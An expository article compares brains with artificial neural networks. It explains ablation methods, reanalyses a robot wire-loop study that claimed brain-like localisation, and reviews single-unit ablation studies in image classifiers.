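# Brains and artificial neural networks compared: shared organisation and the recovery of implicit knowledge from weights

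## Brains, trained networks and the meaning of implicit knowledge

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in those steps. The name and original idea come from the brain, where nerve cells (neurons) pass signals to one another. Brains and trained networks can both work very well even when nobody can point to where a particular fact or skill is stored. One line of research therefore studies trained networks much as neuroscientists study brains, by removing parts, recording activity and tracing connections. Researchers want to find out whether the two kinds of network have a similar organisation, and whether anyone can recover the learned knowledge from the numbers in a form that people can read.

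### Units, weights and training

The basic element of a network is the unit, also called an artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. What comes out is the unit's activation for that input. (Most units also add a constant, the bias, which the example below leaves out.)

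Suppose a unit has two inputs, with weights 0.6 and −0.4. For the input (1, 0.5), its activation is the sum 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the correct answer is 1, the output is 0.6 too low, and training changes each weight in proportion to this error and to that weight's input. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.3 and the second by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. The weights are now 0.9 and −0.25, and the output for the same input is 0.775. The second training example is the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 0.5. The unit gives 0.65, which is 0.15 too high, so both weights fall by 0.075, to 0.825 and −0.325. The unit now gives the correct answer for the second example, but its output for the first has fallen to about 0.66. Both examples have changed both weights, and it is impossible to tell from the value 0.825 alone how much each example contributed to it.

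A real network has layers of units, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. Training adjusts all the weights together over many examples, using backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error in the network's output.

Two designs dominate the research. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in a picture, so a unit that responds to a vertical edge is repeated across the image. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) describes how early units respond to edges, later ones to textures and the last ones to kinds of object. A transformer is the design behind large language models, which learn by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It turns each word into a list of numbers and sends the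 lists through a stack of blocks. Every block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word's list separately. Both parts read from a shared running total, the residual stream, and add their results to it.

### Explicit and implicit storage

An ordinary computer stores a telephone number in particular bits at a particular address, so a technician can find and change those bits without affecting any other number. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018), in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, call this explicit storage. They contrast it with the implicit storage of a neural network, where the same weights serve as memory, instructions and processing, and nobody knows in advance how a given piece of information is distributed across them. Anyone who has the network's file can read the weights, but we lack a translation from the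 weights to what the network has learned. Implicit knowledge, in this sense, is information that shapes a network's behaviour but is spread over its weights, where no one can look it up directly.

A network that gives right answers behaves as if it followed a rule, but many different inner workings could produce the same answers. In 1990 the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to decide when such a system has knowledge of the rule. Budding (2025) applies his proposal to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* Davies places tacit knowledge between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and retrieves it when needed, as an old-fashioned expert system does. It merely conforms to a rule if its answers happen to match. In Budding's example, the answers of a cat and dog classifier might fit "pointy ears mean cat"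 and "slitted pupils mean cat" equally well, so the match doesn't show which feature the network uses. Tacit knowledge requires a structure inside the system that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour, even though nobody can read the rule off directly.

Davies sets three conditions. The inputs and outputs must mean something (semantic description). Inputs with a shared meaning must produce their outputs through a common internal cause (causal systematicity). Those inputs must also share a property within the system that routes them to that cause (syntactic structure). Suppose a network correctly completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and a dozen variants. It might use one mechanism for all of them, or it might have memorised each sentence separately. The answers would be the same in both cases, but an intervention could distinguish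 them, because changing a shared mechanism would alter all the Eiffel Tower answers together, and changing one memorised sentence would alter only that answer. This is why so much of the research consists of intervening on networks rather than observing them.

Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. The word "coffee" produces a somewhat different pattern of activation in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee", so the inputs lack the common property that syntactic structure requires. Budding replies that the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Language models represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning, and she argues that this similarity can play the causal role Davies gave to an identical property. She cites 2022 experiments in which Meng and colleagues changed the weights behind a single fact and found that the model's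 answers to paraphrases changed too, while unrelated answers mostly did not. She calls this evidence preliminary. The edits sometimes failed to carry over to paraphrases or affected other facts, and Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well.

The weakened condition seems reasonable, but it is less precise because it doesn't specify how close is close enough. In practice, the judgement then depends mainly on causal systematicity, which becomes a matter of how many related answers change together and how many unrelated ones stay the same. Some philosophers would also refuse to call a state "knowledge" if it involves no concepts or beliefs, a dispute that Budding sets aside. Sociologists use "tacit knowledge" in another sense. As *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports, Collins and Thorne hold that scientists judge which papers to take seriously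 using a collective tacit knowledge, which is formed in conversation within small expert groups and which language models cannot currently access. This claim is about communities and can be true whether or not a network meets Davies' conditions.

### Robustness and localisation in the brain

Researchers who look for brain-like organisation in networks usually look for robustness to damage and localisation of function. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) mentions an extreme case of robustness, in which people who lose half of the brain to epilepsy surgery early in life can develop close to normal cognitive function. Localisation means that a particular ability depends on a particular part. The plainest examples are the body maps of the sensory and motor cortex, the regions that receive touch and control movement. In these regions,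 each part of the body corresponds to its own patch of brain, as Lillian and colleagues describe.

Much of the early evidence that higher abilities depend on particular brain regions came from single patients. Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2015), in *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*, retell the case of Louis Victor Leborgne. He entered a Paris hospital in 1839, aged 30, after suddenly losing the ability to speak, and stayed for 21 years. After Leborgne died in 1861, the physician Paul Broca examined his brain and found damage towards the back of the lower left frontal lobe. This region became known as Broca's area, and for more than a century textbooks described it as the centre of speech production.

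Later studies have weakened the case as evidence for localisation. Broca preserved the brain without cutting it open, so he described only the damage visible from outside, and a scan published in 2007 showed that it ran much deeper. In *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021) studied 134 people who had survived strokes in the left frontal lobe. Damage to a bundle of nerve fibres near Broca's area predicted lasting speech problems, but damage to Broca's area itself added nothing to the prediction. The finding concerns problems that persist beyond three months, and Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues do not dispute that the area takes part in normal speech. Because a stroke can damage both the area and the nearby fibres, neurologists had for 150 years attributed the lasting effects of damage to the fibres to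 Broca's area.

The opposite view also has a long history. *A little history goes a long way toward understanding why we study* recounts that Karl Lashley, a psychologist of the first half of the 20th century, concluded that memory loss depended more on how much cortex was missing than on which part. Opinion moved back towards localisation in the 1950s. Robustness and localisation can coexist if several parts hold the same information (redundancy) or if other parts take over after an injury. But together they make a loose standard for comparing brains with networks. An experimenter who removes part of a network can report localisation if one ability fails and robustness if none does. Almost any outcome will therefore count as a resemblance unless someone specifies beforehand how much of each a brain-like network should show.

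### Ablation

Ablation means disabling part of a system to see what changes. Neuroscientists have done this to animal brains for about two hundred years, and they call the damage a lesion. The same reasoning applies to artificial networks. The experimenter measures how well the intact network performs a task, disables a component (a unit, a group of units or a whole layer), and measures again. The experimenter then takes the difference as the component's importance for that task.

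"Disabling" hides a choice, though. The later layers of a network expect a number from every unit, so the experimenter has to supply one. Write f(x) for the activation of a component on the input x. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the three usual replacements:

- Zero ablation: f(x) ← 0.
- Mean ablation: f(x) ← the average of f over a set of inputs.
- Resample ablation, also called interchange ablation: f(x) ← f(x̃), the activation on some other input x̃.

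Suppose a unit has activations of 3, 5 and 4 on three sentences, and the experimenter is testing the first. Zero ablation replaces the 3 with 0, mean ablation replaces it with the average, 4, and resample ablation replaces it with 5 or 4, depending on which other sentence supplies the value. All three erase what the unit carried about the first sentence. But this unit never produces anything near 0 in normal use, so the later layers may respond to a 0 in ways that have little to do with the missing information.

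Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put its later layers into states that never occurred in training. To separate the effects, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using sentences it had to complete with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the least harmful constant did only 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Since the constant erases just as much information as these methods do, their additional damage must come from spoofing. Spoofing therefore accounted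 for roughly nine tenths of the damage from zero ablation for the median component on this task.

Which method does more damage depends on the kind of network. In transformers, zero ablation is harsher than mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that even a component irrelevant to the task writes to the residual stream, so setting its output to zero can disrupt later components that do matter. In image networks the order can be reversed. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) found that setting units to zero did significantly less harm than setting them to their mean. This is probably because many units in such networks are inactive on most images, so zero is a normal value for them. A result that holds under all three replacements is more trustworthy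 than one found with zero ablation alone.

Neurologists face a similar problem. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues describe diaschisis, in which an intact brain region stops working properly because a region connected to it has been lost. Removing part of a brain or a network can therefore disrupt a function that the part does not normally perform.

### Double dissociation

When damage to part A impairs task 1 but spares task 2, task 1 may simply be harder, so that any damage would impair it first. The finding therefore does not establish that A serves task 1 in particular. One disputed example is the patient Henry Molaison (H.M.), who could no longer form lasting memories of events after surgery on both temporal lobes. Over three days he still got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror, though each day he did not remember having done it before. Many took this as proof that skill and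 factual knowledge are separate. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* objects that Molaison received spoken instructions every time, and so had the facts he needed while he drew.

A double dissociation is a stronger finding, in which damage to part A impairs task 1 but not task 2, and damage to part B impairs task 2 but not task 1. Difficulty alone cannot explain this, because neither task is always the first to fail. In the textbook example, given in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, patients with damage to Broca's area have trouble producing speech, while patients with damage to Wernicke's area, further back in the brain, have trouble understanding it. The 2021 stroke study is a reason to be careful with the Broca half of the example. Even a clean double dissociation does not prove that a system consists of separate modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points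 to a substantial older literature in which networks with distributed storage produced double dissociations without having separable parts in any strong sense.

### Physical differences and experimental access

Artificial networks still differ from brains in how their units work. An artificial unit computes a weighted sum, whereas the branches of a real neuron filter and combine signals before they reach the cell body. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to imitate one cortical neuron. The table draws mainly on that paper's comparison.

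| Property | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Basic element | Neuron whose branches compute in their own right | Weighted sum and a simple function |
| Communication | Biochemical interactions at synapses, the contacts between neurons | Simple mathematical operations |
| Learning | Changes at synapses, self-organisation | Backpropagation of errors |
| Memory and processing | In the same tissue | Usually separate in the hardware |
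| Energy use | Low | High |
| After damage | Rewiring and partial recovery | Fixed spare capacity, little recovery on the fly |

Two of these rows directly affect the comparison. A brain rewires itself, so a patient examined months after an injury has a different brain from the one that was injured, while an ablated network stays as the experimenter left it unless training resumes. The brain also uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and Han and colleagues note that giving each kind of task its own small set of neurons is one way to save some of it. Standard training does not penalise active units, so if networks still develop specialised parts, saving energy cannot be the only reason specialisation arises.

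Artificial networks are far easier to experiment on than brains. A neuroscientist can record only a limited number of neurons, for a limited time, and the recordings are noisy. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the advantages of working with an artificial network. Researchers can record every unit without noise, on millions of inputs, and the same units will be unchanged when they return to them later. They also have every connection and its strength, whereas even a connectome, a complete map of which neurons connect to which, would not supply the strengths. Different laboratories can study the same network. Convolutional networks also reuse the same weights across positions, which leaves fewer distinct units to study. Olah puts the early visual stages of one well-studied image network at about 1,000 distinct units, compared with some 150 million neurons in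 the first visual area of the human cortex. Barrett and colleagues add that the network's full history is available, including every example it was trained on.

An experiment can be repeated exactly only on the same trained network. Training the same design again from different random starting weights produces a different set of weights, so a claim about networks in general needs several such runs. Finding functions is also difficult, even with complete access to a network. As The Transmitter's *Trading places* explains, identifying which units work together requires, in the worst case, a number of ablations that grows exponentially with the number of units. A layer of only 200 units has about 10⁶⁰ possible subsets to remove. Experimenters therefore have to decide in advance which units to disable together. Lillian and colleagues chose ten groups in a network that steered a robot's metal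 loop along a wire.

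## The robot experiment that looked for brain-like organisation by ablation

Lillian and colleagues, then at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, studied the network from a robot that plays the wire-loop game, in which the player guides a metal loop from one end of a bent wire to the other without touching the wire. They expected ablation to show that the network, like the brain, was robust and had localised functions, and they hoped to use this method to recover the implicit knowledge in its weights.

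### The task and the network

In *Modular Transfer Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Robotics*, Bitter describes the apparatus, which the same research group used for several years. The wire is 150 cm long and can take any shape between its two fixed ends. An industrial robot arm holds the loop, which consists of two metal rods on either side of the wire, and a camera on the tool photographs the next stretch of wire. If the loop touches the wire, an electrical circuit closes and the attempt ends.

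The network receives each photograph, shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels, and produces three numbers, which set how far the loop moves forward (up to 3 cm), moves left or right (up to 3 cm) and rotates (up to 90° either way). It learns by reinforcement learning. It tries movements, and training strengthens those that lead to reward, without showing it the correct ones. In Bitter's version, a collision or a long delay subtracts one point, and every 5 cm or so of progress adds one. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward a movement will bring. Lillian and colleagues ablated only the network that chooses the movements.

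In the robot trials that Bitter reports, the network mastered a simple s-shaped wire after 700 attempts, which took 23 minutes. On a second wire with sharper bends, it immediately made 26 movements without a collision, so it had not just memorised one path. But its steering was still erratic. Lillian and colleagues mention that it rarely learned to go straight ahead, even where the wire was straight.

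The network has three convolutional layers, then two fully connected layers of 400 and 200 units, then the three outputs. In a fully connected layer, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

### Ablating ten groups in five networks

Lillian and colleagues trained five networks from scratch on different wire paths, each until it could complete a wire. They recorded the movements that each intact network chose for 24 images, eight from each of three categories. Then they divided the second-to-last layer, which had 200 units, into ten groups (20 units each, if the groups were equal). They set all the weights and biases of one group to zero, ran the 24 images through the network again and recorded the new movements. They repeated this for each of the other groups, always keeping the remaining nine intact.

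The forward movement hardly varied, whatever the image, so the researchers left it out. The other two movements on 24 images give a list of 48 numbers for each ablation, and ten ablations in each of five networks give 50 lists.

The third group in one network has no particular relation to the third group in another, because training started from different random weights. Lillian and colleagues therefore matched groups by their effects. They treated each list as a point in a 48-dimensional space, where two points lie close together if the two ablations changed the robot's movements in similar ways. They normalised the data from each network and sorted the 50 points into clusters with k-means, a standard method. It places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until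 the assignments stop changing. Groups from different networks that end up in the same cluster count as counterparts.

The experimenter has to choose the number of clusters. Lillian and colleagues tried every number from 2 to 12 and compared the results by their silhouette scores. *Dynamic Clustering of Gene Expression* gives the formula for a single point i:

s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max{a(i), b(i)}

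Here a(i) is the average distance from the point to the others in its own cluster, and b(i) is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score runs from −1 to 1. A point on the border between two clusters scores about 0, and a point deep inside a compact, isolated cluster scores close to 1. Six clusters gave the best average score, 0.309. The scores for all other numbers of clusters were close together, while the score for six was 4.9 interquartile ranges above the median (an interquartile range is the width of the middle half of a set of values).

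### The results and the authors' reading

Removing a group shifted the network's output in the same direction whatever the image, but the shift was large for only a few groups. Three of the six clusters contained groups from all five networks, and the other three from four. Each cluster had its own typical effect. In two of them, removing a group sent the robot strongly to the right, which suggests that these groups normally push it to the left.

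Lillian and colleagues concluded that the units serve six loosely defined roles, which reappear each time the network is trained. They wrote that the network "exhibits clear localization of function", as the human brain does. They also found that the network resists damage like the brain, since no single removal completely destroyed its ability to carry out an action. They explained that the groups of units work together, so removing one that helps the robot move right disables only one pathway.

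Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) later described the robot study more mildly in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, which has the same senior author. They say it showed "a degree of logical organization" and resilience to structural damage.

The analysis below shows how much of the result would appear in any network of this design, brain-like or not. It does not come from the paper or a published critique.

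### Groups without neighbours

Lillian and colleagues anticipated the objection that related units in an artificial network may not lie side by side, as related neurons do in the brain's body maps. They argued that convolutions preserve the layout of the image, so neighbouring units should represent similar things. This is true of the convolutional layers, but they ablated a later layer, after a fully connected layer had mixed information from every part of the image. Swapping any two of the ablated layer's 200 units, along with all their weights, would not change the network's outputs. The numbering of the units is therefore arbitrary, and a group of 20 consecutive units is equivalent to a random sample.

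Ten groups of units drawn at random will still differ from one another by chance. Lillian and colleagues concede that their split might be arbitrary, and they speak of each group's "average function" because its members may do different things. If the split is arbitrary, the groups cannot show that the network keeps related functions together in regions. Individual units might still specialise, but averaging over 20 arbitrary ones is a poor way to find out.

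### A direction built into the design

The one-directional shifts have a partly mechanical explanation. Each output depends on a weighted sum of the 200 activations. Removing a group G changes that sum on image x by

Δ(x) = − Σ wᵢhᵢ(x), summed over the units i in G,

where hᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i and wᵢ is its weight to the output in question. The units in this layer turn negative sums into zero, so hᵢ(x) is never negative, and wᵢ is the same for every image. If a unit has a positive weight to the "move left" output, removing it can only shift the robot to the right or leave the movement unchanged. This holds for every single unit in every network built this way, including one that has learned nothing.

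A group's contribution to the output can change direction, but not easily. For example, two units with weights of 0.5 and −0.2 together contribute 0.8 when their activations are 2 and 1, and 1.1 when their activations are 3 and 2. Their joint contribution turns negative only when an image activates the second unit more than two and a half times as strongly as the first. We should therefore expect many groups to keep the same direction across 24 images, unless the balance of activity within them changes a great deal from image to image.

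Lillian and colleagues had themselves written that if a region were involved in turning left, removing it should change the output for images of left-turning wires. A shift that is the same on every image is weaker evidence of such a role because it is not specific to left turns. It also means that the 48 numbers contain little more information than two, one for the sideways shift and one for the rotation. Any network that can steer both ways needs some units that push left and others that push right, so finding both groups in all five networks is unsurprising.

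Bitter later used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, to examine more directly what networks trained on the same wire-loop game in simulation had learned. Where a network performed well, its output depended mainly on the wire. A network trained without variation in colours and textures depended on irrelevant parts of unfamiliar images, and was expected to steer poorly on those images.

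### How much agreement chance would produce

The most striking claim is that the same roles return in each newly trained network. The evidence is that every cluster contains groups from at least four of the five networks. Suppose instead that the networks had nothing in common, and that the 50 results fell at random into six clusters of equal size, about eight in each. Ten of the 50 results come from any given network, so the chance that a cluster of eight contains none of them is

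40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × … × 33/43 ≈ 0.14.

Each network would therefore have a probability of about 0.86 of appearing in a given cluster, and the average cluster would have members from 5 × 0.86 ≈ 4.3 networks. The observed average is 4.5. Random assignment would also produce two or three clusters with members from all five networks, and Lillian and colleagues found three. In a little over half of such random assignments, every cluster would have members from at least four networks.

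The calculation assumes that the clusters are equal in size. A cluster of only five members would include about 3.4 networks by chance, so finding four networks in every cluster would be more impressive if some clusters were small. The normalisation, however, makes the result less impressive. If it subtracted each network's own average, as normalisation usually does, every network's points would lie on both sides of a common centre, and that alone would spread them over the clusters more evenly than random assignment would.

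The silhouette score of 0.31 does not settle whether the clusters are real either. A point scores 0.31 if its average distance to its own cluster is 69% of its average distance to the nearest other cluster. By a common rule of thumb, an average score above 0.25 indicates weak clusters and one above 0.5 reasonable ones. *Statistical power for cluster analysis* accepts that clusters exist only at 0.5 or above. These thresholds may be too strict for data with many dimensions, where high scores are harder to reach. The distinct peak at six clusters is the strongest part of the result, but Lillian and colleagues compared six only with other numbers of clusters on the same 50 points. K-means divides any data into the requested number of clusters, even if the points form a single shapeless cloud.

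Brain research has had the same problem. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated an analysis that had sorted people with depression into four types by their symptoms and brain connectivity. In their own sample of 187 patients with depression or anxiety, the best solution had three clusters, but the clustering was not statistically significant when they tested it against data drawn from a single bell-shaped distribution. *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* describes how to run such a test with k-means. The researchers generated 1,000 artificial data sets with the same averages and correlations as the real one but no clusters, sorted each in the same way, and counted how often its silhouette score was higher than the real score. The 50 robot results could be tested the same way in minutes.

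### Resistance to damage

Lillian and colleagues trained their networks with dropout, which switched off a random 20% of the units at each training step, or about 40 units in a layer of 200. Since the ten groups are as good as random, removing one was like applying dropout at roughly half the rate the network had been trained to cope with. Lillian and colleagues attribute the brain's robustness to evolution in uncertain and violent environments, but dropout may be enough to explain the robustness of the robot's network. A comparison with networks trained without dropout would be difficult, because Bitter reports that every such attempt at the wire-loop game failed. However, Bitter did not try other dropout rates, which would show whether resistance to ablation rises with the rate.

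The study also measured damage only by changes in the chosen movements on still images. It reports no test of whether a damaged network could still get the loop to the end of the wire. A sideways error of a centimetre or two can end the attempt, so a network may still be able to "move right" but fail at the task.

The group did measure task success in a later study, separate from its work on image classifiers, which began with *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019). In *How Do You Act?* (2020), Meyes, Schneider and Meisen trained networks on three simulated tasks that involved swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a moving cart, or both, and then silenced blocks of neighbouring units. In the task that combined swinging up and balancing, removing either of two particular 20-unit blocks in the 400-unit first layer made the network fail, but removing almost any other block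 of that size made little difference. In the task that required only balancing, the network generally coped with losing up to half of its first layer. Resistance to damage varied with the task and the units removed, and some removals improved performance.

Meyes and colleagues also saw signs that functions were localised in particular layers, which, unlike blocks of units, are real parts of a network. Damage to the first layer mainly harmed the two tasks with a swing-up, and damage to the second mainly harmed the two with a cart. They suggest that the first layer represents the swing-up and the second represents the control of the cart. The pattern resembles a double dissociation, but each task had its own network, so the comparison is between different networks rather than between two abilities of the same network. They trained only one network per task and describe the generality of their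 results as strongly limited.

### Controls that would have made the test decisive

Lillian and colleagues describe their study as a first step and concede that ten groups is a coarse division and that training a robot in real time kept their data set small. Finer groups and more images would help, but less than several comparisons they could have made on the five networks they already had.

The simplest change is to replace zero ablation with mean ablation. This would avoid the artificial disruptions that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) attributes to zeros, and it would also remove the built-in direction from the results. If a group contributes c(x) to an output on image x, and c̄ is the average of c(x) over all the images, zero ablation changes the sum by −c(x), which includes a constant push of −c̄. Mean ablation changes it by −(c(x) − c̄), which keeps the group's average contribution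 and removes only the part that depends on the image. If removing one group in this way spoiled the steering on left-hand bends but not on right-hand ones, and removing another group did the reverse, the network would show a double dissociation.

The choice of groups also needs a control. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped the units of image classifiers by the strength of their connections or by how closely their activity was correlated. They compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Their groups were more important than the random ones more often than chance would predict, although not always on average, so ordinary training can produce some specialisation. The robot study's ten groups were in effect random, with no others to compare them with. Redrawing them many times would at least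 show how far the six roles depend on one particular split. Hütten and colleagues now routinely use 100 random selections for each level of damage. In networks that locate and name the objects in a picture, they also score the two abilities separately. In one of these networks, damage to the part that brings image information into the final stages steadily worsened locating, while naming held up until half of the weights were gone.

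The most informative control would be a set of untrained networks. Lillian and colleagues could have given five networks of the same design random weights, removed the same ten groups from each and clustered the 50 results in the same way. If most of the networks had again shared six clusters, the design and the method of analysis would be enough to explain them, and the clusters would not be evidence of learned knowledge.

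## What removing single units shows about where knowledge is stored

Removing one unit at a time avoids the arbitrary groups used in the robot study. Image classifiers suit this method because every test image has a known correct class. The experimenter removes each unit in turn and records how the accuracy on every class changes. With 20 units and ten classes, this gives a table of 20 rows and ten columns, where each cell shows how much accuracy one class loses when one unit is missing. A row shows which classes depend on a unit, and a column shows whether a class depends on a few units or about equally on all of them.

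### A map from units to digits

Meyes and colleagues, in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, made such a map for a very small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has 784 inputs (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and 10 outputs. After training on 60,000 images, it classified 94.6% of 10,000 new ones correctly. The table shows the results for five of the 20 single-unit removals from the first hidden layer.

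| Unit removed | Overall loss (points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose over 80 points each, 6 and 8 about 30, the rest under 10 |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 improves by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Some of the 1s, 6s and 9s fail |
| 19 | 11.6 | Almost all of the loss falls on 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little change |

Overall accuracy is roughly the average of the ten class accuracies. A loss of 11.6 points could mean that every digit became a little harder to recognise, or that the network almost stopped recognising one digit. The effect of removing unit 19 is close to the second case, which cannot be seen from overall accuracy alone.

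The network cannot recognise 1s without unit 19, but this does not show that the unit contains the network's knowledge of the digit. Removing unit 12, for example, impaired recognition of 1, 4, 7 and 9, but the unit probably responds to a shape that these digits have in common. In a plot that places similar images next to each other, most of the images that the network misread without unit 12 lay close together, across the boundaries between classes. The map can show the loss of this unit only as damage to four digits, because digits are its only categories.

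The improvement in 5s is harder to interpret. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training had sacrificed a few digits to get many others right. A simpler explanation may be that removing unit 3 biases the network towards answering "5". The network answers with the digit whose output is highest. If unit 3 normally raises the outputs for other digits relative to the output for 5, the damaged network will answer "5" more often, and will get more of the real 5s right even if it also mistakes other digits for 5s. Counting those mistakes would distinguish the two explanations.

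Meyes and colleagues then trained 20 more networks from different random weights and compared the columns. On average, the loss for 1 and 4 varied much more from unit to unit than the loss for 2, so recognition of 1 and 4 tended to depend on particular units. But individual networks often departed from this pattern, so how far a network localises a given digit depends partly on its random starting weights.

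### Activity, selectivity and the effect of removal

Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, moved to a larger design with three convolutional layers of 64 units and two fully connected layers of 512. They trained one network on handwritten digits (99.0% accuracy), one on cursive Japanese characters (95.3%) and one on pictures of clothing (91.2%). Removing a small part of a layer had little effect on these networks, so the team removed a random half of each layer and averaged the results over 100 draws.

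The damage still varied between classes. In the digit network, 7 was affected most and 3 least. The digits 2 and 7 depended mainly on the last convolutional layer, while 1, 8 and 9 depended more evenly on all three. These experiments cannot show whether a class that is affected little needs few units or has its information duplicated across several. Meyes and colleagues also checked whether classes that were difficult for the intact network were more fragile. The correlations were positive in all three networks (0.26 to 0.6), but with only ten classes in each, none was statistically significant.

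For single units they used two scores. The first, activation selectivity, comes from neuroscience by way of earlier work on networks:

AS = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average activation on the other classes. A unit that responds equally to everything scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. The second score, ablation-effect selectivity, applies the same formula to the damage:

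AES = (Δ_max − Δ_rest) / (Δ_max + Δ_rest)

Δ_max is the largest change in any class's accuracy after removing the unit, and Δ_rest is the average change in the other classes.

Suppose a unit in the clothing network has an average activation of 6 on trousers and 2 on everything else. Its activation selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. If removing it lowers accuracy by 12 points on trousers and by an average of 3 points on the other classes, its ablation-effect selectivity is (12 − 3)/(12 + 3) = 0.6. A second unit with activations of 0.06 and 0.02, whose removal lowers accuracy by 0.4 and 0.1 points, has the same two scores, although removing it barely affects the network. Ablation-effect selectivity can also exceed 1 when removing a unit improves accuracy on other classes. If trousers lose 12 points and the others gain 3 on average, the formula gives 15/9, or about 1.67. Meyes and colleagues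 dealt with this by rescaling positive and negative scores separately.

Meyes and colleagues then plotted all of each network's units, placing those with similar responses to the test images close together, and coloured the plot by activity, by selectivity and by the effect of removal. Each colouring highlighted different units. In the clothing network, for example, the units most selective for trousers were not necessarily the most active in response to images of trousers. They concluded that none of the three measures alone is enough to show how important a unit is.

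Their evidence is a visual comparison of a few classes in one network per data set, and they give no figure for how strongly the measures disagree. But the conclusion is plausible, because the measures capture different things. A unit that responds strongly to every image doesn't distinguish between them, and a unit that responds to only one class can be dispensable because another unit does the same. Meyes and colleagues also point out that even a large effect of removal may come from the unit itself or from breaking a longer path that runs through it.

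### The dispute over selective units

Researchers often focus on highly selective units because they are easiest to interpret. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* used the same selectivity score to test whether these units also matter most to the network. In a digit classifier, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, meaning that more selective units tended to matter less. This was mainly due to the early layers. In a much larger image network, selective units were no more important than the others.

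Morcos and colleagues also found that networks that do well on new images rely less on single units. They shuffled some of the labels in the training data, so that a network could get those images right only by memorising them. The more a network had to memorise, the faster it generally lost accuracy as units were removed, presumably because memorising uses more of its capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to do damage. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled photographs, the five that did best on new images also withstood damage better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a training technique that keeps each unit's values in a standard range, made networks more resistant to damage and their units less selective. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could be misleading.

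They also found that, with shuffled labels, dropout protected networks only until the share of missing units exceeded the share switched off during training. With correct labels, networks trained with dropout rates of 10%, 20% and 30% were about equally resistant to losing units. A higher dropout rate might therefore not have made the network in the robot study more resistant.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. They used AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points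 (23/365). For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. Removing a selective unit lowered overall accuracy less than removing other units did, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but it lowered accuracy more on the class that suffered most.

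The worst of 365 results will look large even if the damage is random, so Zhou and colleagues ran a control. They rotated the layer's activations in a random direction, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated everything back. This also removes one dimension, but one that mixes all the units. The worst-hit classes lost less accuracy than when real units were removed, so the units were more specialised than chance would explain.

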